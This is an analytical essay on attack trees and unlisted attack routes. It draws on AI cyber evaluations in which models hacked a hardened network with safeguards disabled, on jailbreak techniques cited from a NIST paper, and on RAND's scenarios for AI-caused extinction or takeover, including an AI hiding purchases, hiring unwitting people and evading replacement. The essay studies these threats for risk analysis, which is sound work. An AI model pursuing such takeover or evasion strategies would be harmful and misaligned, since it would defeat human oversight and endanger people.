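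AI can also write patches, but it has been worse at this than at finding flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities in a range of simulated situations. The models seldom blocked every known way of exploiting a flaw without also breaking something, and often they blocked only some of the ways. Stronger models have come out since, so the success rate may be higher now. A partial fix can help the attacker by showing where the flaw is. In *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, Markovic (2026) reports that a growing share of patches are incomplete or can be bypassed.

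Even if AI improves attack and defence by the same factor, the defenders can fall behind. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models how each unpatched flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers, until defenders discover and patch it. In the paper's example, the number of attackers working on a flaw grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20. The defenders stay ahead, but attackers still exploit each flaw 34 times on average.

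Cosandal and colleagues then double the abilities of both sides. Attackers now recruit others twice as fast but leave no sooner than before, so their growth rate rises from 0.15 to 0.55. The defenders' patching rate rises to 1.20, but their discovery rate only doubles, to 0.50. Attackers now outgrow discovery, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. This happens because a few flaws stay hidden from the defenders for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no limit, not because attackers exploit every flaw endlessly. The numbers are invented, and the infinity depends on attackers multiplying without end, but the result is useful because it shows that defenders have to be faster than attackers at both discovery and patching.

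Defenders can also remove bugs without finding them one at a time. Anderson suggested that if half of the dangerous bugs were stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might remove them all at once. Mozilla uses the programming language Rust for a similar purpose, although it can't stop its other work to rewrite decades of older code. A fix like this lowers λ even for attackers who are better at searching than the defender.

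Outside software, defenders find it harder to keep up with a more capable attacker. The routes to the signing key that are missing from the tree include a backup in a supplier's warehouse and whatever might persuade an employee to hand the key over. An AI can suggest some of these, but the company can't scan for and patch weaknesses in its staff as it can in software.

The case for defenders also depends on their AI being about as capable as the attacker's. If the attacker is a superintelligence more capable than any other AI, the defenders have to search with a weaker one. Suppose their AI finds 90% of the 20 unlisted routes, and they close every route it finds. P_U then falls from 0.02 to 0.002 for a thief with q = 0.001, but only from almost 1 to 0.86 for a superintelligence with q = 1.

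## What AI attackers have found where no route was planted

Most tests in which AI systems attack computer networks provide little evidence about q, the chance that an attacker finds a given unlisted route and carries it out, because the test designers plant a route for the attacker to find.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network of this kind called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In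 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Designers who can count the steps in a route already know it, so an attack tree would list it. The score therefore measures how well a model follows a route that somebody has thought of and left open. A model might also find a way in that the designers didn't intend, but the planted weakness means it doesn't need to.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI reported the results of a test with no planted route. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the design went through a security review and threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might get in and is what attack trees are for. The work took five months. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports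 that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

Competent people had looked for routes and defended against the ones they thought of, and then AI models looked for others. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring P_U for a strong attacker. AISI tested three OpenAI models, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

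| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Still, all three models attacked the same network with the same goal, so P_U rose from near zero to near one because the attacker changed.

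The models received a goal and no hints. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges. OpenAI reserves its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", for models that can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Finding unlisted routes is nearly the same ability, and AISI thinks its results support the rating for both Astra models.

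Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 74%, by the 95% standard used for the nuclear accidents. That is a lower limit on the chance of getting in by any route, whereas q applies to each route separately. If the network had exactly one viable route, q was at least 0.74 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but if it had five equally difficult ones, a q of about 0.23 on each would have been enough to produce a 74% success rate.

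The runs are much weaker evidence about λ, the average number of viable routes that the builders of such a network miss, because all twelve break-ins were to the same network. By the same standard, finding a route in the only network tested is compatible with as few as 2.5% of similar networks having one too.

### The router that nobody listed

AISI made the test easier than a real attack in several ways. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public models' help with hacking. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. The builders also turned off one of Windows's protections, which did not work properly inside the simulation, and the network lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The builders knew about both weaknesses, so a route that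 depended on either would have been at least partly listed, and Zero Energy is therefore not a clean measurement of P_U.

Another problem with the test was an accidentally misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no passwords and had to defeat the internal defences, but they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would have.

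Zorz lists this mistake among the caveats, which is right for judging how good the models are at hacking. The next version of the test will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that AISI can measure the two parts of an attack separately. But for anyone estimating a residual branch, the mistake is part of the result. Specialists spent months designing and securing a small network and had outside experts review it, yet they still left an opening that nobody had listed. Real companies misconfigure routers too. Their networks are also larger than Zero Energy and have cloud services and actual employees, which gives an attacker more to search but also more ways in.

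### Real products

AISI built its network for the test, and a simulated company may be easier to break into than software that millions of people rely on. The security company Irregular has tested models on real software and hardware without planting flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from its FrontierCyber benchmark, which has 226 challenges, each with a security goal on a current product. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

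| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

At least 52 of the products therefore had a viable route that GPT-5.6 Sol missed and GPT-6 Astra found. Someone who tested with the older model might have concluded that about 15% of the products could be broken into, when at least 38% could. Nobody knows how many of the other 140 have routes that a better attacker would find. Some of the successes used known flaws in realistic configurations, though, so not every one was a discovery.

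The models did not always do worse on challenges that were predicted to be harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. This could be chance, since Irregular does not say how many challenges each grade contains. But it could also mean that people are poor judges of what an AI attacker will find difficult. If so, an analyst who estimates the probability of each branch from how hard it would be for a human expert will get some of them badly wrong.

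GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, flaws that a product's makers don't yet know about. One was in a widely used database system and let an attacker run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox, which confines malicious code. A real attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox, so in an attack tree the browser flaw would be one child of an AND node.

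Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with the result on Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened. The reason may be that a network joins many products and somebody has to configure every connection correctly, while a single well-defended product has fewer places for a mistake. Or the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which might also do better on FrontierCyber.

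The newer model had improved much more at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular measured how well the models avoided detection on a separate set of short tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. This matters for q because an attacker who finds a route into a monitored network can still lose it by setting off an alarm.

### Defenders' own searches

AISI has also used AI models to search for routes into its own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how models attacked a test copy of the cloud platform its researchers use, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. Over two weeks, the models found several serious flaws that nobody had noticed. One model chained five steps to reach other users' data for less than £150.

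AISI's engineers said they found this route unintuitive and that a routine review would probably have missed it. So the route was unlisted, even though the people running the system study AI hacking professionally. The engineers also said they could follow the route, so it was not the sort of plan Arbital warns about, which people would fail to recognise as an attack even after seeing it.

A basic commercial intrusion alarm flagged none of the AI agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' credentials. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so good monitoring might have made it harder to take over, but a company with only a basic alarm should not count on that protection.

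Asking a model to read source code took the least work to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of these flaws were minor, impossible to exploit, or already handled elsewhere in the code. Only experienced engineers could tell which ones were real, so this method took the most human time overall.

The same thing has happened on a much larger scale in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In October, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, about 6,000 of which people had checked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic's ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 confirmed flaws to maintainers.

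Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's dashboard shows a higher count of repairs because it includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report. The dashboard's total is 629, about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported.

A flaw that defenders have found but not yet fixed is a listed route, as the warehouse backup is once the signing-key company remembers it. An organisation that searches hard for flaws with AI but fixes them slowly could therefore raise its completeness factor without becoming safer.

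Some of the reported flaws are not routes. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid, but they counted duplicates and problems the maintainers don't want to fix. Criminals have also made little use of the real flaws. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of two that attackers had exploited, and most attackers may not need new flaws while old ones still work.

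### Patching a Go program

Even a finished repair may close only one version of a route. The clearest experiments on this are a few years old and involve the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, and KataGo failed to detect the danger in time. Human experts learned the method and used it unaided to beat KataGo.

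In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tested three ways to repair the weakness: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped an attacker newly trained against the repaired program.

Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. A broad "ring attacks" branch in an attack tree would have covered them, but it would have been a mistake to cross that branch off after the first repair. The experiments also show why a single measure of intelligence is a poor guide to q. The attackers were much worse at Go than KataGo but beat it because they had searched for its blind spots.

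Go has simple rules that everybody knows, and an attacker can only place stones. If a defender that strong still has unlisted weaknesses in such a simple setting, an ordinary company very likely has some too.

### From networks to larger goals

For software, q is no longer small. When their safeguards are removed, commercially available models can find at least some routes that skilled people missed, and a search costs a few hundred dollars. The signing-key company should assume that a capable attacker will find an undiscovered flaw in its servers if one is within reach. None of these tests measured how likely an AI is to discover the backup in the supplier's warehouse, or to work out what might persuade an employee to hand over the key.

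They say even less about a goal such as taking control of a country, or of humanity. Software lets an attacker learn quickly. A model can try something, see exactly what happens, and try again a minute later, and in Zero Energy nobody punished it for failing. The Go attackers could practise against a copy of their victim for as long as they liked. An attacker who wanted to take over a country could not practise on a copy of it, and a failed attempt would put everyone on guard. (A superintelligence might need less practice, or might be able to simulate more of what it needs, but no test of current models can tell us that.)

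Breaking in is also only one part of such a plan. Thesis9 points out that Zero Energy does not show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. These steps would sit beside the break-in under an AND node, probably along with many others. A plan with ten independent steps, each with an even chance of success, would work about once in 1,000 attempts. Making the break-in certain would raise that only to about once in 500.

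The risk from a superintelligence could be higher than one in 500, because it could be better at the other nine steps too and could choose among plans that nobody has listed. AISI describes even its results for current models as "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets or better tools might improve them. An analyst who draws a tree for a world-scale goal can use these results to raise the probabilities on the branches that involve breaking into computers. No experiment like Zero Energy exists yet for the branches that involve armies, factories or public opinion.

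## Whether unlisted routes can be ruled out

If the signing-key company could show that its tree contained every viable route, P_U would be zero even against a superintelligence, because no attacker can use a route that does not exist. Mathematicians sometimes prove that something is impossible, and computer scientists have tried to give attack trees the same kind of guarantee.

### Checking a tree against a model

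In *Is my attack tree correct?*, Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017) use the example of a burglar who wants to reach a safe in the inner of two rooms without being caught on camera. The burglar can go through two locked doors, picking up keys and switching off the camera on the way, or climb through a window if somebody has left it open.

They model the building as a set of states. Each state specifies the burglar's location and keys, which doors are locked, and so on. A transition connects two states if the burglar can get from one to the other in a single step. An attack is a path from a state where the burglar is outside to one where the burglar is undetected in the inner room. Every node in the tree gets a goal of the same form, with one condition on the path's first state and another on its last.

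A node in an attack tree has the Over-Match property if every path that achieves its goal also achieves its children's goals, combined as the node requires. If every node has this property, the tree is complete, meaning that no path to the top goal lies outside it. Audinot and colleagues recommend the property to defenders, though they expect that trees drawn by people will rarely fit a system perfectly.

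They then add a second window, in the roof, and a tree whose branches all assume that this window is shut. A burglar who finds it open reaches the safe in one step, by a path that is not in any branch. The top node therefore fails the check, and the analyst learns that a route is missing.

Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues (2019), in *Attack trees: a notion of missing attacks*, define a missing attack as any path that starts where some listed attack starts, ends where some listed attack ends, visits no state twice, and is not in the tree. In one of their examples, a building has two alarms. An intruder can disable them one at a time, in either order, or cut the power and silence both. If the tree contains only the action of disabling alarm 1, three attacks are missing. Two of them merely disable both alarms in turn. The third is cutting the power, which still works if the owner has protected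 alarm 1 against tampering. Pinchinat and colleagues leave it to experts to decide which missing attacks matter.

This definition would miss the roof window. In the earlier paper's model, the burglar can only climb in once the roof window is open, so no listed attack starts from that state. The Over-Match check catches it because the analyst has to state the burglar's goal separately from the branches.

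Both checks can take a lot of computing. For OR nodes the time needed for the Over-Match check grows moderately with the size of the model, but for AND nodes Audinot and colleagues give no fast method. Pinchinat and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a tree covers one given attack is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every tree. The difficulty is that one action can count towards several children of an AND node. A program may have to pick an option for each child and see whether the choices together account for the whole attack, and 30 children with two options each allow about a billion combinations. Finding out whether any attack at all is missing is co-NP-hard, so no fast method is likely for that either. (If no action appears twice in the tree, and the tree uses only the ordinary kinds of node, checking a single attack is easy.)

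The model can also become enormous. The burglar has three possible positions, and seven other facts about the building are either true or false, which makes 384 states. Adding the roof window doubles that to 768. With 50 such facts, there would be more than a quadrillion. Model-checking software can treat many similar states as one, but someone has to decide which differences are safe to ignore.

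### Attacks through what the model leaves out

If the signing-key company's model includes the supplier's warehouse, a formal check will find the old backup even though the analysts left it out of the tree. If they also left the warehouse out of the model, the tree will pass the check without the backup. Formal checks are good at finding unexpected combinations of things somebody has already described. Pinchinat and colleagues say that their notion of a missing attack depends on the model of the system, not on the system itself.

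Some of the best-known attacks on computers work through physical effects that the usual models leave out. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that a computer can take slightly longer to use some secret keys than others, so anyone who times enough operations may be able to work out the key. A model that treats signing with the key as a single step with no duration does not include this attack.

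Rowhammer exploits the way memory chips store data as electric charge. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel found that repeatedly reading one row of memory can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some bits flip. They flipped bits in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to touch, and in 2015 researchers at Google used the effect to take full control of a computer.

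Spectre exploits the way modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. After a wrong prediction, the processor discards the results, so the programmer sees no effect. But the discarded work changes what is in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can infer secrets from how long later memory requests take. Manufacturers had been selling processors that do this for about twenty years when researchers disclosed Spectre in 2018.

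The people who built the older models had good reason to leave out electric charge, since programmers are supposed to be able to ignore it. Human researchers found all three attacks, so it does not take a superintelligence to find an attack that a model leaves out. Engineers can add each effect to their models once they know about it, but a chip will always have more physical properties than its model includes.

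A successful check is still useful because it limits P_U to routes that involve something missing from the model. What remains may be small for a simple device and large for a company with employees.

### What observation can settle

A long record without break-ins does not rule out unlisted routes. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that one is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years do not prove that the password is safe, nor do they refute a prediction that a thief will guess it one day, since the prediction has no deadline.

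A single break-in could refute the claim that closing the listed routes is enough, but no number of years without one could refute the claim that another route exists somewhere. Herley worries that when people justify defences with claims of the second kind, new information can add a defence to the list but nothing can remove one. For example, someone with 100 accounts who followed the standard advice to use a different random password for each would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

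Herley's argument does not rule out using statistics based on clean records and past searches. These can lower an estimate of P_U for familiar attackers, but they can never reduce it to zero.

Proofs of security cannot rule out unlisted routes, because every such proof starts from assumptions about what an attacker cannot do. Herley notes that a successful attack will expose a false assumption of this kind, as Spectre did. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends revising claims of security whenever a counterexample turns up, much as the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that mathematicians improve their theorems. This is sensible for web browsers, but if the attacker is a superintelligence trying to take over the world, there may be no chance to revise the claims after the first successful attack.

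### A proof about AI safeguards

In June 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that, whatever fixed set of safeguards an AI system has, some prompt will get it to disregard its rules. The theorem itself is narrower than the announcement. The result as announced would guarantee that an unlisted route exists, which is almost the opposite of proving that a list of routes is complete.

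Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that blocks certain prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n". There are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Yet for large n the checker cannot accept it for any of them. If it could, a program shorter than n could search through all the proofs, find the first prompt for which the checker accepts one, and print that prompt, which would contradict the proof.

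The theorem therefore shows that some true statements about blocked prompts are unprovable, and those statements are about the length of computer programs. Vassilev's further conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy does not follow, because a filter that blocks every prompt satisfies the theorem's conditions and nothing evades it. Such a filter would be useless, but the proof doesn't use the fact that useful filters let some prompts through, so it doesn't establish the conclusion for them either.

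A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. Its proof has two cases. The statement is false in one of them, so the checker correctly fails to prove it.

NIST's conclusion may well be true anyway. Vassilev describes how people hide harmful requests in poetry, role-play and pictures made of typed characters, and he cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. There are also far more possible prompts than anyone could test. These are better grounds than the theorem for NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks, keep updating the safeguards, and prepare to recover when one fails.

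The theorem does not apply directly to attack trees. Even a valid proof that every useful filter has some prompt that gets past it would show only that a viable route exists, not how likely a given attacker is to find it. NIST's stated goal is to make the search take more resources than attackers have, which could work well against criminals but much less well against an attacker that searches far more efficiently.

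### Assumed and proven limits

Some limits hold for every attacker. Arbital gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where only 5,478 positions can arise and a computer can check them all to confirm that a careful player never loses. The rules define every possible move, so the check omits no route to a win unless someone acts outside the game, for example by attacking a player.

Arbital's other example, that no chemist will turn lead into gold, holds only for chemical reactions, which leave the nuclei of atoms unchanged. In 2025 physicists at CERN reported that near-collisions between lead nuclei in their particle accelerator had knocked out protons and produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold in four years. That is too little to matter to a thief, but it shows that a goal can be impossible by every method in one science and possible by a method in another.

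Mathematicians sometimes treat a limit as settled long before anyone proves it. Two results from the autumn of 2026 show what can happen when they do.

The first concerns multiplying very large numbers. Since 1971 mathematicians had suspected that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes AI-generated algorithms from OpenAI that need very slightly fewer. David Harvey, who helped find the first method to reach n log n, wrote that month that people widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

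Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) discusses the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, that Anthropic and then OpenAI released that month. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to compute the determinant of a large matrix, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

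Experts had believed in both limits, but one turned out to be false and the other has since been proved. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such beliefs fail, but they show that an attack tree should include a branch for the failure of an assumed limit, with some probability assigned to it. That probability should depend on how badly the limit would have to fail for the attack to work. For example, the new multiplication algorithms save so little that they would not affect a system designed with a reasonable margin.

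The signing-key company also relies on an assumed limit. Its secret key has a public partner, which customers' computers use to check the signatures. Anyone who could calculate the secret key from the public one would not need to steal it. Cryptographers believe that this calculation would take an impossibly long time, but nobody has proved it, and VP ≠ VNP does not imply it. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do the calculation quickly for the most widely used kinds of key.

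Proven limits deserve much more trust, but only for the exact problem they cover. VP ≠ VNP is about computing the permanent exactly, with ordinary numbers. In an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. If a matrix has no negative entries, a fast method based on random sampling can approximate the permanent as closely as needed, so an attacker who needed only a good approximation could ignore this limit.

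The one-time pad is a cipher that is about as close as any defense comes to being unbreakable, however intelligent the attacker. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that if the key is random, as long as the message, and never reused, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length. A superintelligence with only the encrypted text could do no better than guess. Yet American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages encrypted this way, because the Soviet Union had printed some pages of key twice.

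### RAND's three extinction scenarios

Plans to take over the world have no agreed rules or theorems. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that debate over whether such plans are plausible intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety. In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published one of the more careful attempts to find their limits. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

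The team tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It considered only the death of every human, and asked whether an AI could cause this, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's findings on the three scenarios.

| Scenario | Could it cause extinction? |
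|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way |
| Engineered pathogens | The team could not rule it out |
| Deliberate overheating of the Earth with industrial gases | Yes, but it is unclear what AI would contribute |

Extinction is hard to cause mostly because people are numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer writes that even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors too.

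The team also identified four things an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to conceal what it was doing, and the ability to keep going once there was nobody left to maintain it. RAND concluded that the attempt would fail if any were missing, so they are children of an AND node in an attack tree. They are not independent, though, because an AI that is very good at persuading people could presumably persuade some of them to give it control of a factory. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

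The study has no residual branch for routes it did not list. Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but the team did not analyse this. The report does say that a capable adversary might realistically combine several of the three methods studied. It concludes that extinction would have to be deliberate, but only for "the three scenarios examined in this study".

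That caution is appropriate because the hypothesis was about what people can describe. If the team had failed to describe any threatening scenario, it would have learned little about plans that only a superintelligence could devise.

### Bottlenecks and unknown plans

The argument for doubting unlisted plans is that they would face many of the same obstacles as the listed ones. An essay in the magazine Noema calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because of the many physical limits the AI would have to overcome. In RAND's overheating scenario, for example, an AI would need a few hundred megatons of gas, so it would need chemical plants on a vast scale and would have to hide them from inspectors. Chemical plants take time to build however clever the designer is, and at present they need people to build and run them.

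The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three fields. A shortage of chemical plants, for example, stops only the plans that use them. A commenter on the reply objected that a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools, and that a critic should first name a strategy RAND had missed. The request is fair, but meeting it would only add one route to the list.

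The argument is easier to settle when the obstacle is part of the goal itself. Any plan to kill all humans, listed or not, has to reach people on remote islands. If defenders can show that every route to a goal includes a particular step, they can guard that step without knowing the routes. RAND's requirement that the AI keep operating after society collapses is less clearly part of the goal. An AI that did not care about its own survival might start a process that finished without it, and Vermeer notes that the most powerful greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years.

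A takeover has fewer unavoidable steps than extinction. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked over anything else it wanted to do. The Rotterdam comparison understates the difficulty of a takeover, because the German army was already inside the Netherlands when the city was bombed, and an AI would need some equivalent. But it does show that RAND's figures for survivors don't indicate how hard a takeover would be.

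Human cooperation is probably the weakest of the bottlenecks. RAND thought an AI would need either human help or capable robots to spread a disease, and the Observatory replied that an AI could steal money and hire people. Large projects already employ thousands of people who know little about what the projects are for. But each person hired might become suspicious and tell the police.

Before a takeover, a patient AI could avoid any step that looked suspicious, but the longer it waited, the greater the chance that someone would discover it or replace it with a newer system.

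### Evidence against "it will find a way"

Critics of these arguments complain that "a superintelligence will find a way" is compatible with anything that could happen. Proponents can say that an AI that failed was not intelligent enough, or that nobody can think of a workable plan because the plan is beyond us. The Observatory partly concedes this, writing that "number crunching would do little to either prove or disprove such a scenario".

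Herley's analysis helps to show that the prediction is flawed because it has no deadline and its condition can be reinterpreted to fit any result. He gives the example of warnings that begin "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", where nobody can ever show that an attacker was motivated enough. The condition "sufficiently intelligent" has the same problem.

Taken literally, the claim is false, since no attacker, however intelligent, can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe or break a properly used one-time pad. Most people who make it presumably mean that a superintelligence will find a way if there is one. That is a plausible claim about q, an attacker's chance of finding and using a given route, but the danger also depends on λ, the average number of viable unlisted routes.

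For computer networks, people can test the sum of the two. Suppose one person predicts that the best available model, given a week and $1,000, will break into 95% of networks defended as carefully as Zero Energy, and another predicts 50%. They try the model on ten new networks. If it breaks into all ten, that result is about 600 times as likely under the first prediction as under the second. If it breaks into five, that result is about 4,000 times as likely under the second.

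The claim would also be weaker if several generations of much stronger models broke into the same products as their predecessors and no others. The remaining products would then probably have no route that this kind of attacker could find. So far, though, newer models have broken into products and networks that older ones had failed to break into.

Nobody can run such a test on a takeover, but researchers can test parts of one. They could measure how often an AI persuades people to break rules they have promised to keep, or how large a purchase it can hide from auditors. They could also track how many laboratory experiments an AI needs to develop a new material. If AI systems became far better at design but still needed as many experiments as human scientists, there would be a stronger case that time and materials limit what an attacker can do. Those limits would offer much less protection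 if the number of experiments fell a hundredfold.

People who trust in bottlenecks should make the same kind of prediction. RAND's hypothesis does well here, because a single convincing scenario would refute it, and the team reported that overheating the Earth might be one. Someone who thinks an AI will always depend on human workers could say what would change their mind, such as a chemical plant that runs and repairs itself for a year with nobody inside.

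## Which uses of attack trees survive

An analyst who can neither measure P_U nor show that it is zero can still use an attack tree to draw conclusions that hold whatever P_U is, but not those that depend almost entirely on it.

### Conclusions that hold whatever is missing

If the estimates on the listed branches are right, P_K is a lower bound on P_T, which is enough to rule out some defences. A board that tolerates a risk of at most 5% should reject the signing-key company's defences, because the listed routes already give 5.9%. Finding more routes could not lower that figure, though it could fall if the tree has left out obstacles the attacker would face.

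For costs, an incomplete tree gives an upper bound rather than a lower one. If the cheapest listed route is an employee who would hand over the key for $50,000, the key costs a thief at most $50,000, and an unlisted route can only lower that cost. Defenders usually want to know that stealing the key would cost more than it is worth. The tree can't show that, because a thief might be able to take the old backup from the supplier's warehouse for the cost of hiring a van.

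A tree can also refute a claim that something is safe, since one working route is enough. If the company says that nobody acting alone can reach the key, but the employee in the bribery branch can, the claim is false no matter how many other routes the tree omits. The route has to work in practice, though, and including it in the tree doesn't prove that it does.

A tree helps testers decide where to start, because it shows which estimates matter most. If the chance of getting past the second login check is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the probability of the credentials branch rises from 0.02 to 0.1 and becomes the largest in the tree, so that check is worth testing early. Not knowing P_U does no harm here unless the testers try only the routes in the tree. The company could show the tree to only some of the testers. If the others get the key by a route outside it, the company also learns something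 about P_U.

### Thresholds, fixes and rankings

Now suppose the board's limit is 10%. The OR rule gives a P_T of 0.10 or less only if

P_U ≤ 1 − 0.90 / 0.941 ≈ 0.044.

The tree shows how much risk the board can accept from unlisted routes, but not whether their actual risk is below that amount. If there are on average 20 viable unlisted routes, the attacker's chance of finding and using each one has to be below about 0.2%. Against an attacker that finds and exploits every route, the company has to be about 96% sure that no unlisted route exists. Closing all three listed routes would help only a little, because P_U would still have to be below 0.10.

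The value of a fix also depends on P_U. If the company closes the bribery and server routes, only the credentials route remains, and P_K falls from 0.059 to 0.02. The total risk falls by less:

reduction in P_T = (1 − P_U) × reduction in P_K.

The factor 1 − P_U appears because a fix makes no difference when the attacker would have succeeded by an unlisted route anyway. If P_U is zero, the two repairs lower the total risk by 3.9 percentage points. If P_U is 0.86, the figure for the better attacker in the earlier model, they lower it by 0.5. (That attacker was also twice as good on the listed routes, which would bring the saving to about 1 point.)

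Suppose a theft would cost the company $10 million and the repairs cost $200,000. The repairs prevent an expected loss of about $389,000 if P_U is zero and about $54,000 if it is 0.86. They are worth the money only if P_U is below about 0.49, and the tree gives no information about P_U.

The tree's ranking of repairs is more reliable. The same factor multiplies the benefit of every fix to a listed route, so the fix that lowers P_K most also lowers P_T most, as long as no fix changes P_U.

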